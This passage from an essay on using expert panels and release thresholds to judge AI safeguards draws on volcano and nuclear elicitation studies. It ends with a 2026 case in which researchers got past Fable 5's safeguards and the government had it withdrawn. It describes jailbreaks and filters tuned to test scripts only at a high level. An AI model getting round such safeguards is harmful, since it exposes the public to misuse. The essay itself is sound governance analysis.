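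Nobody died in the eruption between June 1997 and 2014. The restrictions probably explain much of this, because they kept people out of valleys that flows could fill. But more than two-thirds of the population had left the island by the end of 1997, and most of those who stayed had moved north. We can't tell from this record how many more people would have died if the same scientists had only discussed the danger and given their advice in words.

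The evidence that officials valued the process is better. Clay and colleagues found that the formal meetings gave policy a clearer and more consistent basis. Aspinall and Wadge report that the local authorities liked a chart comparing the risk from the volcano with everyday risks. But Montserrat had no agreed limit on tolerable risk, so officials never had to follow a release rule like the invented company's. The island's experience shows that a panel can inform decisions for years, but not what happens when a decision is supposed to depend on the panel's number alone.

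A fixed limit would also have increased the pressure on the scientists. In *Modelling risk and risking models*, Donovan and Oppenheimer (2014) studied how Montserrat's zones blurred the boundary between science and policy. The Governor could order evacuations, generally on scientific advice, and a line on a hazard map could determine whether someone could insure a house. The scientists knew this when they chose the inputs to their models, and reviewers who estimate S likewise know which estimates would permit a release.

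### The Reactor Safety Study and its successors

Nuclear regulators have a harder problem because the events they fear most almost never happen. When the Reactor Safety Study came out in 1975, reactors had less than 200 years of combined service. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the study therefore took its pipe failure rates mainly from oil and gas pipelines and adjusted them for length. For some components, failure rates from different sources differed by several powers of ten. In his 1991 book, Cooke used this spread to argue that analysts needed a way to test experts.

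In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary. Two months later, a stuck valve let coolant escape from a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and the core partly melted. The study had identified small leaks and operators' mistakes as important sources of risk, so its analysis was useful even though its overall numbers were much less certain than reported.

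Later studies treated expert judgment more openly. For NUREG-1150, a 1990 report on severe accidents at five American plants, the NRC convened formal panels on questions that data and computer models could not settle. European and American teams then studied the consequences of nuclear accidents together, combining the NUREG-1150 procedure with many elements of Cooke's. That work led to a European guide to elicitation, published in 2000, which standardised the methods.

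### Twelve experts on broken pipes

The NRC's study of pipe breaks shows how a regulator handles estimates that it can barely check against experience. American reactors must have emergency cooling that can cope with a sudden, complete break of the largest pipe. The NRC considered such a break extremely unlikely and wanted to know whether it could base the requirement on a smaller break. To decide, it needed to estimate how often breaks of each size would cause a loss of coolant.

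The NRC's *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequencies Through the Elicitation Process* (NUREG-1829, 2008) reports the answers of 12 experts. They included employees of the reactor builder Westinghouse and the plant operator Exelon, researchers at American national laboratories, specialists from Swedish and German nuclear safety bodies, and several consultants.

Commission staff first tried out the exercise on colleagues. The panel then met to agree on the issues and practise giving numerical judgments. Four members calculated how often pipes would break in a few precisely described base cases. Each expert estimated how much more or less often other pipes would break than those in the base cases, giving a median, a 5th and a 95th percentile, and a reason for each comparison. Facilitators spent a day with each expert, and the experts could revise their answers afterwards and again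 at a final meeting.

The staff calculated a complete set of break frequencies from each expert's answers and took the geometric mean across the panel, without weighting the experts by their scores on seed questions. They also widened the ranges of the experts who seemed most overconfident, but had no test results to show how much widening each person needed.

For pressurised water reactors, the more common American type, the panel's estimates for one reactor in one year were:

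| Size of break | Median | Mean | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than half an inch | 1 in 260 | 1 in 140 | 1 in 43 |
| More than 7 inches | 1 in 3.2 million | 1 in 630,000 | 1 in 160,000 |
| More than 31 inches | 1 in 830 million | 1 in 34 million | 1 in 12 million |

For the largest breaks, the mean frequency is 24 times the median because a small chance of a much higher frequency pulls the mean up. The experts largely agreed about what makes pipes fail, but they disagreed about how often breaks occur, and the 95% confidence bounds on the group's estimates spanned as much as a factor of 1,000.

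The choice of average affected the results more than anything else the staff tested. Suppose three experts put the yearly chance of a break at one in a billion, one in 100 million and one in 100,000 (invented figures). The geometric mean is about one in 22 million, while the ordinary mean is about one in 300,000, roughly 70 times as high. The staff preferred the geometric mean because it stayed close to the middle of the panel and no extreme answer could dominate it. It is a reasonable summary of typical opinion, but it hides the most important answer if the third expert has noticed a way for pipes to fail that the others missed.

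The NRC did not recommend one set of estimates for every purpose. When its staff chose a pipe size for the proposed rule, they considered all the sensitivity tests as well as the summary estimates. This approach accounts for the uncertainty, but it lets staff decide how to weigh the results after seeing them. That freedom may be acceptable for a regulator that must explain its decisions in public, but a company that stands to profit from releasing an AI system should choose how to average its experts' estimates before it sees the results.

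The staff could check the panel's estimates against experience only for the smallest breaks. For boiling water reactors, the panel's mean estimate was less than 20% above the rate of events reported up to the end of 2006. For pressurised water reactors, it was about twice the reported rate. Most reported leaks in reactors of this type came from the thin tubes in steam generators, and for tube leaks the panel's estimate nearly matched the reported rate. For the other small breaks in these reactors, the estimate was almost five times the reported rate because the experts expected more trouble from a form of corrosion that cracks metal parts.

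The close matches are weak evidence of the experts' skill, since many of them had started from the same operating experience. The fivefold difference would be a better test, because the panel gave a reason for departing from the record there. If such breaks stayed rare in later years, either the experts were too pessimistic or the plants dealt with the corrosion. No larger break had ever occurred, so the estimates in the lower rows of the table could not be checked against events.

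### SSHAC and the case against seed questions

Nuclear plants must also withstand earthquakes. In the 1980s, the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and an industry research institute separately estimated the hazard at plants in the eastern United States and got very different results for the same sites. The Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee, or SSHAC, examined why. In *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (1997), Robert Budnitz and colleagues concluded that many of the main pitfalls were in how such studies used experts, not in the seismology.

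The procedure now named after the committee separates three roles. Resource experts supply data. Proponents argue for a particular model, such as one for how shaking weakens with distance from a fault. Evaluators question both groups, then set aside their own preferred models to represent the centre, body and range of technically defensible views. Independent reviewers follow the work from the start and can object if the evaluators dismiss a defensible model without good reason.

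Evaluators record their conclusions in a logic tree, in which each branch is a possible model and carries a weight. In an invented example, they give a weight of 0.7 to a model that puts the yearly chance of damaging shaking at one in 10,000, and 0.3 to one that puts it at one in 1,000. The combined yearly chance is 0.7 × 0.0001 + 0.3 × 0.001 = 0.00037, or about one in 2,700. In simpler studies, the evaluators are individuals or one team. In the most elaborate studies, known as Level 4, several evaluators each build a tree and a facilitator combines the trees, normally with equal weights.

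Supporters have good reasons for doing without seed questions. An evaluator has to represent the views a whole field could defend, but seed questions test what the evaluator personally believes. Nuclear plant designers care about shaking so strong that it might occur at a site once in 10,000 years or less often, and experts who are good at predicting frequent small earthquakes may know no more than others about rare large ones. Evaluators also spend months learning from each other, so a score from the start of the study may be out of date by the end.

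Critics answer that someone still has to choose the weights on the branches, and that nobody has tested how well that person does it. If the whole field is overconfident, an accurate picture of its views will be overconfident too. *Performance-based expert judgement* (Aspinall 2005), presented at a workshop on earthquake hazards for nuclear facilities, starts from the premise that experts are not all equal and proposes ranking them by performance. Aspinall's 2006 chapter also cites research suggesting that having experts interact produces worse results than combining their judgments with simple mathematics. That research doesn't show that seed questions are necessary, because an equal-weight average is also a simple mathematical combination.

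SSHAC's method is better at making sure a study covers every serious model, while seed questions are better at identifying experts whose ranges are too narrow. A panel on AI safeguards could use both methods. Members of the safeguards team could argue as proponents, outside testers could argue against them, and the reviewers who give the percentiles could answer seed questions first.

SSHAC studies have won official acceptance. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, the NRC required plants in the western United States to reassess their earthquake hazard with one of the more demanding forms of the procedure. The method met more resistance in Switzerland, where a Level 4 study of the country's nuclear plants produced higher hazard estimates than earlier work. Jens-Uwe Klügel, who worked for one of the plants, published a long attack on the method in 2005. His employer had an interest in a lower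 estimate, but the dispute was hard to settle because checking either estimate against actual earthquakes would take longer than a human lifetime.

Performance weights don't guarantee that decision-makers will accept the result either. For a claim by Kuwait over the health effects of the first Gulf War, six experts gave best estimates ranging from 13 to 2,874 deaths. Equal weights gave 82 deaths, with a 90% range of 18 to 400, and performance weights gave 35, with a narrower range of 16 to 54. Aspinall reports that the United Nations commission hearing the claim refused to admit such evidence because it was "not actual data".

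### Conditions for AI safeguards

The volcano and nuclear panels worked under conditions that an AI company only partly shares.

| Condition | Montserrat | Pipe breaks | AI safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| How soon outcomes appear | Usually within a year | Small breaks over many years, larger ones perhaps never | S within 60 days of release, severe harm perhaps never |
| How often the question returns | About every six months | Rarely | At each release, but about a changed system |
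| Whether the hazard adapts to the defence | No | No, though new kinds of corrosion can appear | Yes, because attackers learn |
| How fast the system changes | Sometimes within hours | Over years | Within days if the company changes a filter |
| Who employs the experts | Mainly universities and the observatory | Industry, laboratories, safety bodies and consultancies | Often the company or firms it pays |

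S resembles the Montserrat questions because its value becomes known soon enough for reviewers to learn from it. The yearly chance of a catastrophe resembles the bottom row of the pipe-break estimates, and good results on S would not make estimates of that chance much easier to trust. AI safeguard failures can also go unnoticed in a way that pyroclastic flows cannot, because a user who gets past a filter and keeps quiet may never appear in any statistics. The company can therefore learn about its safeguards from a planned test like the one that measures S, but not simply by waiting for reports of harm.

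Officials can compare repeated assessments only if the question stays the same, so the Montserrat scientists kept their method unchanged from 1997. An AI company could keep its test scripts unchanged for the same reason, but its engineers might then tune the filters to those scripts. S would fall from one release to the next even though real attackers did as well as before. Independent testers could avoid this by keeping some scripts secret and replacing others each time.

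The most serious difference is that attackers can adapt to safeguards, whereas volcanoes do not respond to precautions. The NRC told its panel to assume that plants follow the regulations and to ignore deliberate violations, but most safeguards against misuse have to stop deliberate evasion. Once someone publishes a working jailbreak, thousands of people can use it the same day, so past success rates can suddenly become useless. Adaptation also limits how much a panel can publish. The Montserrat committee published its full reports within weeks, but a safeguards panel that explained every weakness it had discussed would be helping attackers.

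Speed of change matters because every estimate assumes something about the future. The pipe-break panel assumed that plants would run much as they had before, so the NRC could use the panel's estimates for about 15 years. The volcanologists on Montserrat did not assume such continuity, and their assessments were valid only until the next significant event, when they had to reassess. A company could adopt the same rule by listing in advance the events that would invalidate an estimate, such as a newly published jailbreak, a change of filter or the discovery that a filter had not been running.

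The last condition is the easiest for a company to change. The British government appointed the Montserrat committee. Its members did not stand to profit from keeping an area open, although island politicians often wanted people to stay. The pipe-break panel included people from companies that would benefit from looser rules, but also people from safety bodies, and the regulator chose the panel, ran the interviews and published the result. An AI company that selects the reviewers, pays them and decides whether to publish has none of these protections. It could hand all three tasks to an outside body without changing the questions.

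## Making the go/no-go call from the panel's result

A panel's combined distribution covers many possible values of S, but the company can only release the model or hold it back. Under a release rule, the company takes one number from the distribution and compares it with a limit. Organisers can choose that number in several ways, and their choice can affect the decision as much as the weights given to reviewers.

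### Expected harm, probabilities and percentiles

To apply a limit on expected harm, an analyst multiplies each possible level of harm by its probability and adds up the results. This sensibly gives worse outcomes more weight, but the analyst needs a figure for the harm at every value of S. An average can also hide a small chance of catastrophe. A 1-in-1,000 chance of $500 billion in damage has the same expected harm as a certain loss of $500 million, but many people would accept only the certain loss.

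The invented company instead limits the probability that S exceeds 20. With this rule, the company doesn't need to estimate the harm at each value of S, but a result of 21 counts the same as a result of 100.

The company's rule can also be written as a limit of 20 on the 80th percentile, which always leads to the same decision. The percentile shows how far the panel's estimate is from the limit in the test's units. The probability is easier to check by hand because, unlike a pooled percentile, it is a weighted average of the reviewers' answers.

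| Rule | Performance weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of S at most 20 | 10.6, release allowed | 17.8, release allowed |
| Probability that S exceeds 20 at most 0.20 | 0.13, release allowed | 0.32, release blocked |
| 80th percentile of S at most 20 | 16, release allowed | 29, release blocked |
| 95th percentile of S at most 20 | 25, release blocked | 57, release blocked |

If the limit applied to the mean, the company could release even with equal weights, because A's and C's low values offset B's high ones. The mean also depends heavily on a guess by the analyst. Of A's mean of 7.05, 2.75 comes from spreading A's top 5% of probability evenly between 10 and 100.

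A limit on the probability is the best of these rules for safeguards. Preferably, it would be paired with a second limit for much worse results, such as a 1% limit on the probability that S exceeds 50. Reviewers would have to give that second probability directly, since A's and C's percentiles contain almost no information about it.

### Who may set the limit

Any limit on a probability implies a view about the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let W be the loss from releasing a model whose safeguards are inadequate, and D the loss from holding back a model whose safeguards are adequate. If the probability of inadequacy is p, the expected loss is pW from releasing and (1 − p)D from holding back. These are equal when

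p = D/(D + W)

A limit of 0.20 therefore fits someone who considers a wrongful release four times as bad as a wrongful delay. A limit of 0.01 implies a ratio of 99 to 1. A ratio of four to one may be reasonable if a wrongful release means a poor result on a scripted test, but hardly if it means thousands of deaths.

A professional tester may estimate S better than anyone else, but knowing how to break filters doesn't help with choosing that ratio. Testers have no special knowledge of how much danger the public should bear so that a company can sell a product and its customers can use it. Most of the people at risk don't profit from the product, and they didn't choose the reviewers.

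*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 experts in autumn 2024 to rate their agreement with 98 statements on a scale from −2 to 2. A threshold here is a point beyond which a company must take further safety measures.

| Who should set thresholds | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| AI companies alone for now, governments later | −1.03 |
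| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |

Respondents agreed even more strongly that conflicts of interest can influence the process (1.54) and that companies may downplay risks to stay below a threshold (1.44). They supported input from academic institutions (1.43) more than input from the people most affected (1.04) or the general public (0.66).

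The survey is useful evidence of what specialists would accept, but it can't settle who has the right to set the limit. Most of the people invited belonged to an expert network of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, and AI experts have no more standing to assign that right than to set the limit themselves. Companies' conflict of interest is a stronger argument against leaving the limit to them. A legislature, or a regulator acting under a law, can set limits on behalf of the people who bear the risk. Where no law sets a limit, the company's board has the legal power to choose one. It should consult people outside the company, publish the limit with its reasons, and let an independent body check the result.

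Respondents were also lukewarm about automatic rules. They agreed that risk thresholds should inform deployment decisions (1.22), but they averaged 0.00 on whether to treat thresholds as strict decision rules, mainly because they considered current risk estimates unreliable. An average of zero could mean indifference or an even split. The invented company's rule partly meets this objection because a result above 0.20 blocks release, while a lower one allows release without requiring it.

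Another option, which respondents supported (0.90), is a middle zone between clearly unacceptable and broadly acceptable risk. In this zone, a company must add protections unless their cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If the invented company had set the zone's lower boundary at 0.05, its result of 0.13 would have required it to look for further safeguards before release.

### The decision in the invented example

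With performance weights, the official result is 0.13, so the company may release the model. Equal weights would have given 0.32 and blocked the release.

The panel's report should give the decision-maker a table like this one.

| Reviewer | 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles | True values in the four intervals | Probability that S exceeds 20 | Performance-weight result without this reviewer | Equal-weight result without this reviewer |
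|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 10 | 1, 6, 2, 1 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.45 |
| B | 10, 30, 60 | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| C | 2, 8, 25 | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.38 |

With performance weights, the company could release the model whichever reviewer it removed. This offers limited reassurance because B already has no weight, so removing B changes nothing. The equal-weight column is more informative, since only removing B brings the result below 0.20.

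The report should therefore also show how much B's exclusion depends on the seed questions. If A and B swapped seed records, B would get 39% of the weight, A would get none, and the result would be 0.39. The company would then have to hold the model back, even though nobody's opinion about S had changed.

The decision is fairly robust to luck on a question or two. If two of B's six misses had fallen inside the 90% ranges (counts of 2, 3, 3 and 2), B would have regained about 8% of the weight, but the result would still have been only 0.18.

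The decision-maker also needs B's argument about outside testers, in B's own words, and a note of which version of the model and safeguards the reviewers judged.

### When another test is worth the delay

A trial of newly written scripts could address the disagreement between A and B, but it has value only if some possible result would change the decision.

Suppose wrongly holding the model back would cost $10 million and wrongly releasing it would cost $40 million, the same four-to-one ratio as before. These and the following figures are invented. At a probability of 0.13, the company would release the model, with an expected loss of 0.13 × $40 million = $5.2 million. A perfect test would remove that loss, so no test can be worth more than $5.2 million.

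A real trial makes mistakes. Suppose it gives a bad result 80% of the time if S would exceed 20, and 10% of the time if it would not. If the company holds the model after a bad result and releases it after a good one, its expected loss in millions of dollars is

0.13 × 0.2 × 40 + 0.87 × 0.1 × 10 = 1.9

The first term covers bad safeguards that pass the trial, and the second covers good safeguards that fail it. The trial is therefore worth $5.2 million − $1.9 million = $3.3 million, before subtracting its cost.

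| | Starting probability 0.13 | Starting probability 0.32 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision without the trial | Release | Hold |
| Expected loss without the trial | $5.2 million | $6.8 million |
| Probability after a bad result | 0.54 | 0.79 |
| Probability after a good result | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Expected loss with the trial | $1.9 million | $3.2 million |
| Value of the trial | $3.3 million | $3.6 million |

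If the testers and a ten-day delay together cost $1.5 million, the trial is worth running under either set of weights, so people who disagree about the weights can still support it. The trial would also settle that disagreement, because a bad result would put both probabilities above 0.20 and a good result would put both below. The hypothetical company should run the trial before using its permission to release.

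A weaker trial could have no value. If it gave a bad result 40% of the time with inadequate safeguards and 30% of the time with adequate ones, a bad result would raise the probability of inadequacy from 0.13 to only 0.17, and the company would release anyway. Even the better trial would have no value if that probability started at 0.01, since a bad result would raise it to only 0.07.

The $40 million figure is the weak point in this calculation. If the company counts only its own losses, such as lawsuits and lost customers, it will undervalue testing, because most of the harm would fall on other people. The trial's error rates are also judgments, which the facilitator can elicit from people who have run similar trials.

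### How people can game or misuse a panel

Someone who sees the experts' answers before choosing a method can usually find a respectable one that gives the result they prefer. Of the five combination rules applied to this panel, two allow release and three block it. A facilitator who had scored 15 seed questions could choose ten of them in 3,003 ways. Depositing the questions, the cutoff, the combination rule and the limit with an outside body before the first interview prevents this. If the questions are secret, the company can publish a cryptographic hash of the file, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the file. The plan must also cover extra trials, because otherwise a company that dislikes the result could keep commissioning trials until one gives the result it wants.

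With equal weights, any one reviewer in a panel of three or four can block a release by exaggerating. A reviewer who gives a probability of 1 adds 1/n to the result, where n is the number of reviewers, and in a panel that small this alone exceeds 0.20. No single optimist has the same power, because a probability can't go below zero. If A had said 0 instead of 0.04, the equal-weight result would have fallen only from 0.32 to 0.30.

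A panel of ten reduces one person's maximum contribution to 0.10. Cutting off extreme answers would be a worse remedy because it would also silence a reviewer who had found a real flaw. The facilitator should instead ask anyone who gives an extreme answer for a written reason, show what the result would be without that answer, and score everyone's estimate of S when the test ends. Scoring gives reviewers who expect to serve on the next panel a reason not to exaggerate.

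False precision is often accidental. Cooke's approximate and exact scoring methods give 0.13 and 0.14 for the same answers, so the third digit in a reported result of 0.129 would be meaningless. Rounding helps, but 0.19 would still look clearly different from 0.21. Organisers can declare in advance that any result between, say, 0.15 and 0.25 is too close to call and requires another test or safeguard.

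A company may also use the panel to shift responsibility, for instance by announcing that independent experts cleared the model when they only estimated S. The company itself chose the limit and decided that S was a good enough measure of danger. A named executive should sign a statement taking responsibility for both choices and explaining any departure from the rule. Reviewers should have the right to correct the company publicly if it misdescribes their work.

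### A timetable for one release

Most of the work has to come before the model is final. The rest could be timed around a US executive order of June 2026. According to the law firm Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, companies can voluntarily give the government up to 30 days to assess a leading model before they share it with trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days. A panel could work during the same 30 days, as in this suggested schedule.

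| Time | Work |
|---|---|
| 12 to 8 weeks before the model is final | The board or regulator sets the limit. An outside body recruits reviewers and checks their interests. |
| 8 to 2 weeks before | The facilitator writes the target question, collects seed questions, tries them out and deposits the plan. |
| Last 2 weeks before | Reviewers practise and answer the seed questions. |
| Day 0 | The company freezes the model and safeguards and gives reviewers the evidence. |
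| Days 1 to 7 | Reviewers study the evidence and try the safeguards themselves. |
| Days 8 to 12 | Reviewers give first estimates, discuss them and give second estimates. |
| Days 13 and 14 | The analyst scores the seeds, combines the estimates and tests how sensitive the result is. |
| Days 15 to 25 | Independent testers run an extra trial if the plan calls for one. |
| Days 26 to 30 | The decision-maker reads the report, makes the call and signs it. |
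| 60 days after release | Testers finish measuring S, and the facilitator scores the reviewers' estimates. |

The schedule has little slack. The plan should exclude any seed question whose answer hasn't arrived by day 13, regardless of who benefits. If the company changes a filter after the reviewers have answered, the reviewers must answer again. The company would also need permission to show the model to outside reviewers while the government was still assessing it.

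### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Companies may have trouble finding out whether they need that permission. The administration had not released its framework for these reviews as of October 2026, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists the framework's coverage of models among the unknowns. Conner calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system. His earlier article for the Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), notes that the June 2 order expressly disclaimed any mandatory licensing. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models.

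Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. On the evening of June 11, Amazon gave officials a report showing how its researchers had got past Fable's safeguards, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The next day the government barred all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned on July 1.

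The two sides disagreed first about what had happened. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports that the presidential adviser David Sacks said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that officials had called at 1 p.m. and given the company 90 minutes to take the models down, without explaining the threat. An official said the two sides had already talked for hours that morning. Only records and witnesses could resolve that dispute, so a panel of safeguard experts would not have helped.

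They also disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described it as narrow and said other public models could find the same minor software flaws. Sacks argued that a way around the barrier to a cyberweapon would almost have to be serious. In *白宫向Anthropic摊牌*, the journalist 张 reported that the National Security Agency had concluded that users could get past the safeguards to sensitive cyber, chemical and biological capabilities.

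These claims are compatible, because a bypass can exist and still add little to what attackers can already do. The public evidence favours Anthropic on how much the bypass added. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) acknowledges that Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit one of the flaws, but reports that all eight other models Anthropic tested could do the same. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report, thought the government's response was out of line with it. But Anthropic ran the tests and gave Moussouris the report, and the government may have had unpublished evidence.

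A direct test was the right way to compare Fable with other models, without a panel. Reviewers could have estimated what nobody could yet measure, such as the chance that someone would turn the narrow technique into a universal jailbreak within 60 days. They could also have made the argument over severity more precise. Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on how much capability they add, how many tasks they work for, how easy they are to use, and how easy they are to discover. A facilitator could turn the last criterion into a forecast by asking how many of 20 testers who haven't seen the technique will find it within 40 hours.

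A panel would have been most useful before the release. Anthropic had said at launch that some jailbreaks were likely, so the discovery of a narrow one should have changed few minds. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a panel had given a probability of 0.13 that the safeguards were inadequate. Suppose also that the probability of someone finding a narrow jailbreak in the first week was 0.90 if the safeguards were adequate and 0.99 if they were not. Finding one would then raise the probability of inadequacy only from 0.13 to 0.14. If the corresponding probabilities for a universal jailbreak were 0.02 and 0.40, finding one would raise it from 0.13 to 0.75. Anthropic and the government could have agreed in advance which discoveries would justify withdrawing the model and who would check them.

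The remaining disagreement was about what standard to apply and who could impose it. Anthropic argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases in the industry. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) also noted that perfect resistance to jailbreaks may be impossible. Reviewers could estimate how many models would fail such a standard, but they couldn't say whether the protection would be worth losing those models, or whether export controls were a proper way to impose the standard. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process under a law passed for that purpose.

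The settlement didn't supply a public standard. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests. That supports Sacks's view that the company could fix the problem, though a repair that took up to 18 days doesn't show that it could have done so in 90 minutes. According to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests. The clairvoyant would have to ask what he meant by "alignment", so his statement doesn't set a standard.
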